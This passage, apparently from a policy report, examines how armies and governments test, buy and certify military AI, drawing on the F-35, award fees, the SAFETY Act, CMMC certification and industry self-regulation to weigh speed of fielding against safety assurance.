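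A single army can impose a circuit breaker on itself. It might withdraw the latest version of a munition's target recogniser if more than two attacks in any hundred hit the wrong kind of vehicle. The threshold would have to be secret, or the enemy would try to trigger a withdrawal with decoys. A pause is also less disruptive with software, since troops can go back to the previous version instead of fighting without the weapon.

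### What buying early cost the F-35

Concurrency means buying a weapon in quantity before its development and testing are finished. Supporters argue that this gets the weapon to troops years earlier and keeps the factory busy. The best-known attempt is the F-35 fighter, which Scharre notes went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, later the Pentagon's chief buyer, called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

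Testing then found faults in a design that the factory was already building. In 2010 a bulkhead in the version that lands vertically cracked after about 1,500 hours of simulated flying. The hook on the aircraft-carrier version repeatedly failed to catch the wire that stops the aircraft on deck. Engineers had to change the design and rework finished aircraft. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2013 that rework would cost about $1.7 billion, including about $900 million for the first 63 aircraft, or roughly $14 million each.

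The Pentagon responded by buying more slowly. It had once planned to order 1,591 aircraft by 2017, and by 2012 it had cut this to 365. Without that change, many more aircraft would have needed rework.

Still, $1.7 billion was only about 0.4% of the programme's expected cost, then nearly $400 billion, so the rework bill alone is a weaker argument against concurrency than the F-35's reputation suggests. The delays were more serious, and they show that buying early did not make the programme fast. The original plan called for full production in 2012, but operational testing ended only in 2023, and the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. Concurrency was not the only cause of the delays, since the aircraft was extremely complicated and its software was late.

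The F-35 also exposed a weakness in the testing law. Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 aircraft, all officially at a "low rate", by the time the Pentagon approved full production. Under the law, the Pentagon must explain low-rate purchases above a tenth of the planned total, but it can still make them.

From July 2023 the Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year because an upgrade to their computers was not ready, and Lockheed parked the finished aircraft. The Pentagon then accepted them with reduced software that was good enough for training but not for combat. A customer can evidently stop deliveries even in its largest programme, though it may settle for less than it ordered.

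Concurrency should cost less for AI when the fault is in the model. Replacing a faulty model on 10,000 munitions may require only an update, whereas replacing 10,000 inadequate cameras would mean reworking hardware, as with the F-35. But an update cannot undo attacks the munitions have already made.

### The case for speed

The United States moved firmly towards faster development and fielding in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated other work. That argument has some merit, because the army, navy and air force have their own test organisations, which run most of the trials. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the office exists to check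 their work. With half the staff, it must spend longer on each programme, examine programmes less closely or examine fewer of them.

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The department also wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

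Like the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, the Biden administration's 2023 strategy emphasised adopting commercial models quickly, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). But the 2026 version has much more specific projects and leaves out ethics.

The best evidence for moving fast comes from war. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier. The GAO found that the Army wrote a fix within days, but that it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

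A weapon can also stop working because the enemy adapts. American Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite, at first hit more than half of their targets in Ukraine. After Russia learned to jam them, the rate fell below 10%, according to Ukrainian assessments that the *Washington Post* reported in 2024. The shells had passed their tests, but the results no longer predicted how they would perform. Ukrainian drone makers often change their drones' radios and software within weeks for the same reason, and a year-long approval process would leave Ukraine with drones that Russia could already defeat.

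Delay can also keep a less safe system in use. Suppose the current recogniser errs in 2% of encounters. A new one would err in 1%, but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that raises its rate to 5%. An army expects to fight for 180 days, and can either test the new version for 30 days or field it now.

| Policy | Average error rate over 180 days |
|---|---|
| Test for 30 days, catching any fault | 1.25% |
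| Field now; find any fault after 60 days and go back to the old version | 1.2% |
| Field now; never find the fault | 1.4% |

The numbers are invented, but fielding first is slightly better if troops notice faults within two months and worse if they don't. The fault at Dhahran was found because users had recorded data and reported it. A drone crew sees its drone crash, but an officer who approves targets from a server may never learn that one of them was a bus, so fast iteration will improve the targeting system much less. The case for speed is therefore strong for jamming-resistant radios and weak for software that identifies people or forecasts an enemy's plans.

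Supporters of tighter checks also argue that a real lead would be a reason to test more. The strategy says that the United States must "build on its lead", and in Armstrong's model a team that knows it is well ahead has room to take more safety precautions. The strategy's claim that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" might be true of a particular system in a particular war, but the memorandum offers no evidence that it is true in general.

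Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, called the 30-day target "extraordinary" in WashingtonExec (2026). She also noted that when the board waives a safeguard, the strategy does not require a replacement. If testers could run 50 trials a day, the 3,000 trials for the imaginary munition would take 60 days, and the next model might arrive before they finished. The target applies to commercial models rather than recognisers built for weapons, but the Pentagon also wants commercial models to help plan attacks.

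The board cannot waive laws, so the statutory requirement for operational testing still applies to the programmes it covers. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 has no such protection unless Congress writes it into law. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to write frameworks for AI security and for ethical principles in buying AI. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, predicts that the Pentagon will carry out those duties in a way that favours speed and fewer constraints.

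### Results so far

The strategy has given more people access to AI. The Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million personnel, the month before the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, followed in June.

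These results concern access. The strategy requires officials to measure how quickly they deploy systems, how much people use them and what difference they make to missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. It does not require them to count errors. Heavy use could even be a bad sign if officers rely on a system because they have stopped checking it. No public figures show whether faster fielding has made American systems more or less reliable, so neither side can yet cite the strategy as proof.

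### Reviewing models before release

The same administration has accepted a brief pause in civilian AI. President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 for the review of advanced models, but he withdrew it because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The withdrawn draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the final order set the limit at 30 days.

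The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
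3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies agreed to the detailed framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A foreign army or a small weapons company could therefore build on a capable model that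 nobody had reviewed.

Government pressure has made the process less voluntary than the order suggests. In June, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). That month the government also used export control law against Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers the framework voluntary "in name only". Stratfor objects that such restrictions slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. Both criticisms would be easier to assess if the thresholds were public.

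The review does not settle the main question for military AI, which is whether a model performs military tasks reliably. A model that poses no hacking threat might still include a nonexistent enemy unit in an intelligence summary. The order does not require anyone to test for such errors, or to delay military use of a model that performs badly. But the early access could be useful to the Pentagon. If developers agreed, its testers could start on military tasks during the 30 days before release and continue through the 30 days that the January strategy allows afterwards. This would give them at least 60 days with each model while still meeting the Pentagon's own deadline.

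## Can manufacturers be rewarded for building safer systems?

Testers could learn more in those 60 days if the company had already searched its model for faults, but the search costs money and the company may earn nothing from it. Suppose two companies offer an army munitions with the same range, price and delivery date. One has spent $4 million collecting pictures of vehicles under netting and retraining its target recogniser, which now makes half as many mistakes. If the army can't tell that the recogniser is more accurate, it has no reason to pay that company more, and the other company can charge less.

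The US defence market seems to give manufacturers little reward for building safer systems. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concluded that Pentagon buying rewards only timely delivery and performance. Committee members from the defence industry, and experts who briefed the committee, thought that security flaws had no perceptible effect on a contractor's market position. Some incentives even favour flaws, because contracts often treat fixing a vulnerability as extra work, so the customer pays the company to correct its own mistake. The committee conceded that hard data are scarce. It studied software security rather than recognition errors, but recognition errors are probably even harder for a buyer to notice.

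Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that opacity and incomplete tests make a supplier's claims hard to check. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, write that suppliers often make this harder by revealing little about how they train their AI. Rewarding a company for meeting a standard also requires the customer to set one, which sometimes doesn't happen. Toh and Gledhill describe an augmented-reality headset on which the US Army might have spent almost $22 billion. Four years after the first award, auditors found that officials had still not defined how acceptable the headset had to be to soldiers.

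### When a reward is large enough

A company that cares only about money will do extra safety work if

(p₁ − p₀) × R > c,

where R is the reward, c is the cost of the work, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of receiving the reward with and without the work. Suppose the reward is $10 million and the work costs $4 million. If the company has a 0.9 chance of the reward with the work and a 0.8 chance without it, the work brings in only $1 million on average, so the company skips it. If the chance without the work is 0.3, the work brings in $6 million and the company does it.

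The army could also make the first scheme work by raising the reward, but it would have to offer more than $40 million. Learning to tell careful companies from careless ones will often be cheaper. Real companies also care about their reputations and the troops who use their products, so some would do the safety work anyway. But a careful company that loses money on safety may not win many contracts.

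### Extra profit

The Pentagon has long experience with award fees, which are extra profit that a government customer may pay a contractor after judging its performance. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), auditors examined a statistical sample of 93 contracts, drawn from 597 that carried award fees or similar incentives. They estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid out 90% of the available fee. The total came to about $8 billion, and it bore little relation to results. Four troubled programmes show this most clearly:

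| Programme | Development cost above baseline | Share of available award fee paid to main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter (F-35) | 30% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

The Comanche contractor's share was only five percentage points below the median. On a $10 million fee, that difference is $500,000, which would not pay for much safety work. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials also moved unearned money into a later period, where the contractor could try again to earn it. The Joint Strike Fighter programme did this with all of its unearned development fee, so its contractor could miss targets and still receive, in effect, 100%.

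The fees were generous partly because officials often judged how the contractor behaved rather than what it delivered. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on things like how responsive managers were and whether paperwork arrived on time. Officials believed that fees had improved performance on 77% of the contracts, but the improvements they described were mostly in how attentive managers were.

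A customer can set stricter terms, as the Missile Defense Agency did for its Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles. The contractor had received 95% of its award fee despite delays and rising costs, so in 2002 the agency tied the fee to a successful demonstration by the end of 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of the $73.6 million on offer. The stricter terms saved money but did not get the laser working on time. A reward can make a company try harder at something it knows how to do, but nobody yet knows how to build a recogniser that works everywhere.

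The Pentagon tightened its rules on award fees from 2006, banning them for unsatisfactory work and telling officials to link them to results, according to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009). Auditors estimated that limiting second chances to earn missed fees in eight programmes would save more than $450 million by late 2010. Congress also cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of the fees it had carried over, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. But some programmes kept offering second chances, or paid up to 84% of the available fee for merely satisfactory work. Federal rules later banned second chances and capped the fee for satisfactory work at 50%.

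The Pentagon paid less for poor work, but these savings don't show that the work improved. In 2009 it still had no good way to tell whether award fees improved results. The studies looked at cost, schedule and capability, not safety. If officials found it hard to withhold money from a satellite programme whose development cost had doubled, they would probably find it harder to withhold money over an error rate that few people outside the programme understood.

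### Access to contracts

Older research that the GAO cites found that the prospect of future contracts can motivate a company more than additional profit. The private security industry has tried a reward of this kind. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqis in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Three years later, 58 security companies signed an International Code of Conduct, promising to limit their use of force, vet and train their guards, and report incidents.

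Signing required almost nothing of companies, and more than 700 had done it by 2013. That year governments, companies and campaign groups set up an association to certify and monitor members and hear complaints. Membership brought fees and scrutiny, and only about 135 companies joined at the start, so signing had evidently meant little to the rest.

Some large customers then gave companies a reason to comply. The Pentagon paid to develop a management standard for the industry and required its security contractors to follow it. The US State Department made membership of the association a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats. Companies outside the association had no chance of winning that contract (p₀ = 0), so they had a strong incentive to join.

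The incentive to behave well was weaker. Auditors can check a company's training records, rules on force and complaints procedure, but they are rarely there when a guard decides whether to shoot at a car. A careless company with good paperwork may therefore be almost as likely to get a certificate as a careful one. It is hard to tell whether certification made guards less violent, because the most dangerous work in Iraq shrank after American troops left in 2011. Companies with less demanding customers could also ignore the scheme, as Russia's Wagner Group did.

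An army can compare target recognisers more easily than security guards. It can show the same 10,000 pictures to every bidder's recogniser and exclude those that make too many mistakes, whereas it can't rerun a shooting in Baghdad with a different company's guards. It would have to apply the rule even when a favoured supplier failed, and companies may doubt that it would. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of a cybersecurity certification scheme for its suppliers four months before it was due to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A company that had paid early to meet those requirements might wait longer next time.

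### Protection from lawsuits

Governments can also reward a company by limiting what it would owe if its product failed. After the September 2001 attacks, some American companies were reluctant to sell security products because one failure could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002. A company sends the Department of Homeland Security evidence that its product works, and the department can grant two main levels of protection. "Designation" limits the company's liability after a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets. "Certification" requires a closer review of whether the product is safe and performs as intended. It gives the company a presumed defence against liability claims, which a claimant can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application.

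Few companies applied at first, but by the mid-2010s the department had granted several hundred approvals, including to makers of explosives detectors and to sports stadiums for their security procedures. The approvals show that companies value the protection, but they don't show that products became safer. Courts have also barely tested the act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM invoked it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied.

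Military suppliers have a separate protection called the government contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

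The duty to warn gives companies a good reason to disclose known faults but little reason to look for new ones, because a company that never tests its recogniser on vehicles under netting won't have any failures from that test to disclose. The defence also fits machine learning badly. If the army specified only an accuracy figure and the company chose the training data and the model, a court might decide that the army had never approved the feature that failed. AI companies might then ask for broader protection, perhaps modelled on the SAFETY Act, which covers only terrorist attacks that cause harm in the United States.

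Broader protection from liability could make companies less careful. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of causing an accident for which the company would owe $100 million, and a $2 million fix would cut that chance to 2%. The fix would save the company $3 million on average, which is more than its price. If the government caps the company's liability at $20 million, the fix would save only $600,000, so the company would not make it. The government would need to require the fix before granting the cap, and it can do that only if somebody has found the fault.

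Lawsuits are a weak threat to weapon makers when the victims are foreign civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992. Protection from such suits is therefore worth little to a company, and it would remove one of the few ways for victims to learn what went wrong. Protection could be worth more where a product might injure an army's own soldiers or people at home. Retraining the model should suspend any such protection, as it would a safety certificate. The SAFETY Act rules already end protection if a company, without approval, changes its product in a way that could make it much less safe or effective.

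### Faster approval

The Army, Navy and Air Force each often take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, according to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. A young company can run out of money in that time, so it might do a lot of safety work for a quicker answer. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a joint board that would sort AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Review |
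|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, logistics, predicting repairs | 15 days, for a model that another service has certified |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting | A full evidence-based safety argument and joint approval |

The tiers depend on what the military will use the model for, not on how good the supplier's evidence is. This puts the most review effort where mistakes are most dangerous, but a careful maker of targeting software would wait in the same queue as a careless one. Evidence helps mainly in the second tier, where a certificate from one service shortens the review by the next. At present, the Navy does not have to look at the Air Force's evidence for a similar model. Courtney also proposes that a standard file accompany each model, listing its training data, components, known weaknesses and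 the results of attack tests.

An army could also reward safety evidence by reviewing a weapon sooner if its supplier hands over a complete safety case and the raw test data. This works only if companies without good evidence have to wait longer. Suppose that approval five months early is worth $10 million to a company, and that $4 million of testing raises its chance of early approval from 0.3 to 0.9. The testing is then worth $6 million, more than it costs. But if waivers from the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board gave a company with thin evidence a 0.8 chance of early approval, the same testing would be worth only $1 million.

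Suppliers would also have a reason to argue for a lower tier. The server that recommends launchers as targets is a targeting tool, but its maker could call it an aid to intelligence analysis and ask for the 15-day review. Courtney does not estimate the cost of the scheme and expects the services to resist it because each would lose some control over its own testing.

On 23 October 2026 the US Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets companies test their code against the Army's security standards before they bid. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army's acting chief information officer wants companies to get a green tick within minutes. The check looks for security flaws and would not detect that a recogniser confuses fuel lorries with launchers. An army could offer a similar service that tests recognisers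 on a secret set of pictures, so that a company would learn its score before spending money on a bid.

### Could companies game the measure?

They would certainly try. A company that could submit its recogniser to that service every day could keep whichever version scored best and gradually tune it to the secret pictures. The army would have to limit the number of attempts and use fresh pictures for the test that decided payment. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's test manual already calls for government test data independent of the contractor's training data.

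A badly chosen measure can also reward a useless product. If the army paid only for a low rate of attacks on the wrong vehicles, a company could earn the money with a recogniser that hardly ever triggered an attack, so the measure would also have to count missed launchers. Paying for a low number of reported incidents would discourage people from reporting them.

Even an unbiased measure gives a weak incentive if the result depends too much on luck. Suppose the $4 million of work cuts a recogniser's error rate from 2% to 1%, and the army pays $10 million if the recogniser passes a test.

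| Test | Chance of passing with 2% errors | Chance of passing with 1% errors | Average gain from the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trials, no errors allowed | 36% | 61% | $2.4 million |
| 300 trials, up to four errors allowed | 28% | 82% | $5.3 million |

The safety work pays for itself under the longer test, but under the short one the company does better to skip it and hope to pass. An army that saves money on testing may therefore buy less safe weapons, even if it spends generously on rewards.

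Some faults will appear only in service, so part of the reward should depend on how the system performs later. The GAO found one American missile contract that let officials recover award fees if they discovered faults after paying. Another, for the THAAD missile defence system, offered the contractor $25 million for a hit in an early test flight and required it to give the Pentagon a $15 million credit for a miss. The difference between a hit and a miss was therefore $40 million for the contractor, although the Pentagon would pay at most $25 million. For software that recommends targets, random checks of its recommendations could decide whether the company keeps its reward.

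### Would small firms be shut out?

A large contractor could survive a $15 million penalty that might bankrupt a start-up. Safety work also costs a small company more in proportion to its sales. Collecting pictures and running trials might cost $4 million whether the company sells 100 munitions or 10,000, but the reward usually grows with the size of the order. If a small order carries a reward of $3 million, the reward won't cover the cost of the work, even if the army can tell perfectly which companies have done it.

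This could hurt safety as well as competition, because smaller companies have much of the expertise in AI. In Britain, ten suppliers account for 39% of the defence ministry's procurement budget, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The ministry has tried to bring in a wider range of suppliers, and about half of the 26 on a recent £900 million agreement for AI decision support are small or medium-sized British firms. CSIS suggests letting a civilian AI assurance certificate count towards defence approval, with extra checks for military use, so that companies selling to both markets would not have to prove the same things twice.

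Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish the error rates, documents and tests they expect from suppliers. Large contractors can learn these requirements from contacts in the ministry, but a newcomer may discover them only after building the wrong product. Newcomers also need access to testing. Project Gatekeeper initially required a Pentagon identity card, which a company new to defence is unlikely to have, though the Army plans to accept an ordinary government login. Outside assessors with security clearances are also scarce, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, and waiting for one is hardest on small companies.

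Governments could lower the cost further by paying for the trials and charging companies only for repeated attempts. They should hold small companies to the same standard as large ones, because a small company's munition does as much damage as a large company's when it hits the wrong target.

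## How can a buyer know that a manufacturer complies?

Testing a finished munition cannot show an army whether the manufacturer protected its training data from tampering or left awkward failures out of its records. For requirements like these, the army can accept self-attestation, in which the supplier declares that it complies, or insist on third-party certification, in which an outside assessor confirms it. The Pentagon has tried to move its supply chain from self-attestation to outside checks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC is meant to protect sensitive data from hackers, not to check whether weapons work, but an AI safety certificate would run into many of the same problems.

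### Why declarations were not enough

Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to meet a federal security standard with 110 requirements, such as staff training and two-step logins. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, for eight years the government relied largely on companies to report their own compliance. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

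The review covered only ten contractors, but if even a quarter of such contractors had complied fully, all ten in a random sample would have failed only about 6% of the time. A company could fail by missing a few of the 110 requirements, so the review is stronger evidence that companies' declarations were unreliable than that their systems were easy to hack. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

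The Pentagon had set up CMMC in 2020 to verify what companies declared. Contractors complained about its cost and complexity, and in 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would suspend the pilot and rewrite the rules, as GAO reported. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the three levels in the revised version:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
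|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Phase I of the programme, which began in November 2025, let contractors meet the new rules with self-assessments. Phase II would have required outside assessments for many contracts from 10 November 2026.

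The outside assessors are private firms that examine a contractor's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test selected security measures. Each firm must first pass a Pentagon assessment of its own systems and then get authorisation from The Cyber AB, an accreditation body.

The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors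 were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. The Pentagon could make the same changes to CMMC fairly cheaply, since The Cyber AB already keeps a register of assessors.

### Too many companies for too few assessors

The Pentagon has estimated that 220,000 to 300,000 companies work in its supply chain and that roughly 80,000 would need an outside assessment under Phase II (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). GAO found that The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessor firms by December 2025. The country had 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment.

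Because certificates last three years, 80,000 companies would need about 27,000 assessments a year. If each assessment needed one lead assessor, every lead assessor would have to finish almost two a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

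The cost is harder to estimate. CSIS reports a Pentagon estimate that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of this would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation and paperwork. The estimate reasonably leaves out the cost of meeting the standard, because contractors should have been meeting it since 2017.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small firms, included more of those costs. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reports SBA estimates of up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The two groups of firms may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that outside certification adds about $205,000 and that almost two-thirds of the cost would remain without it.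 Much of the complaint about CMMC therefore concerns the security standard, which is still in force.

### The suspension and the 60-day review

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, which would delay new weapons. It also cited the shortage of assessors. Contractors must still protect sensitive information and assess themselves, and the Pentagon will inspect some of them. But its programme managers may no longer require outside certification, even where they think it necessary. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), they must also remove the requirement from existing contracts when they next extend or amend them.

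The best argument for the suspension is that the programme had spread to companies that did not need it. CSIS explains that large contractors were demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors with no access to sensitive information, in case they received some later. A newcomer might have to pay for new systems and an assessment before competing for its first contract. In an October 2025 report, the compliance company CyberSheath found that only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for Phase II. If the Pentagon had kept to its deadline, it would probably have lost suppliers or issued many waivers.

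In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), former Pentagon chief information officer Katie Arrington opposes loosening the standard. A stolen weapon design does the same damage whether it came from a small company or a large one. Some evidence also suggests that self-assessment has not become more reliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Two industry surveys described in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) show a similar gap between contractors' confidence and their ability to prove compliance. The companies behind those surveys sell compliance products, so they gain from such findings, but contractors have little reason to invent doubts about themselves.

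The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Its questions to industry included whether self-assessments improve security in practice, according to Holland & Knight (2026), although it had already decided to rely on them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the suspension. Many responses came from contractors that would have had to pay for the audits, but even The Cyber AB, which depends on the audits, supports cutting duplicate paperwork.

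Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, promised to publish the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The 60 days ended in mid-September. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the outside assessments were still on hold in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon. The firm argues that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). Five months after the suspension, the Pentagon had proposals for reform but still relied mainly on declarations.

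### What happens to the AI security rules

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into CMMC and its contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) lists the dangers the framework must address, including poisoned training data, tampering and accidental leaks. The framework will cover a model's code, data and weights (the numbers set during training). The most capable systems will face the strictest requirements.

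The suspension did not repeal section 1513, so officials can still write the framework and put it into contracts. But while the suspension lasts, they cannot require a CMMC certificate from an outside assessor in those contracts. An AI company would declare its own compliance, and the government would check only the companies it selected.

The law also leaves plenty of room for delay, because it sets no deadline for the framework and requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against slower AI development. A status update to Congress was due by 16 June, four weeks before the suspension, so any timetable in it may already be out of date. A broader review of the Pentagon's AI security, under section 1512, was due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner.

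Declarations would probably be less reliable for AI than for ordinary cybersecurity. An employee can easily check whether a login needs a second step, but confirming that nobody has tampered with any of ten million training pictures is much harder, so a company could honestly declare that its data were clean and be wrong. An outside assessor could trace where the pictures came from, or plant a few altered ones to see whether the company's checks detect them.

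A three-year certificate is also a poor fit for a target recogniser that changes every month, because the company would release 36 new versions before the certificate expired. Davies has said that CMMC should depend less on one-off checks. For AI, it would make sense to certify how a company protects and retrains its models, and to test each version separately. Even perfect compliance with section 1513 would not show that the imaginary munition can tell a lorry from a launcher.

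### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Companies in an industry can also police one another, which requires fewer government inspectors. American chemical companies tried this after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For more than a decade the programme did not require outside audits, and it had no explicit penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

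King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, became cleaner faster than other companies. They used the emissions that chemical plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. To compare plants as different as a large chemical refinery and a small paint factory, they measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to join, so a customer who took membership as a sign of a clean company would often have been wrong.

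Companies chose whether to join, and those that did might have polluted even more without the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds.

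One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, weapon makers might police themselves fairly well when it comes to preventing explosions in their factories, but badly when it comes to keeping their munitions from hitting the wrong target.

### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

American nuclear operators built a much tougher system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. The inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants.

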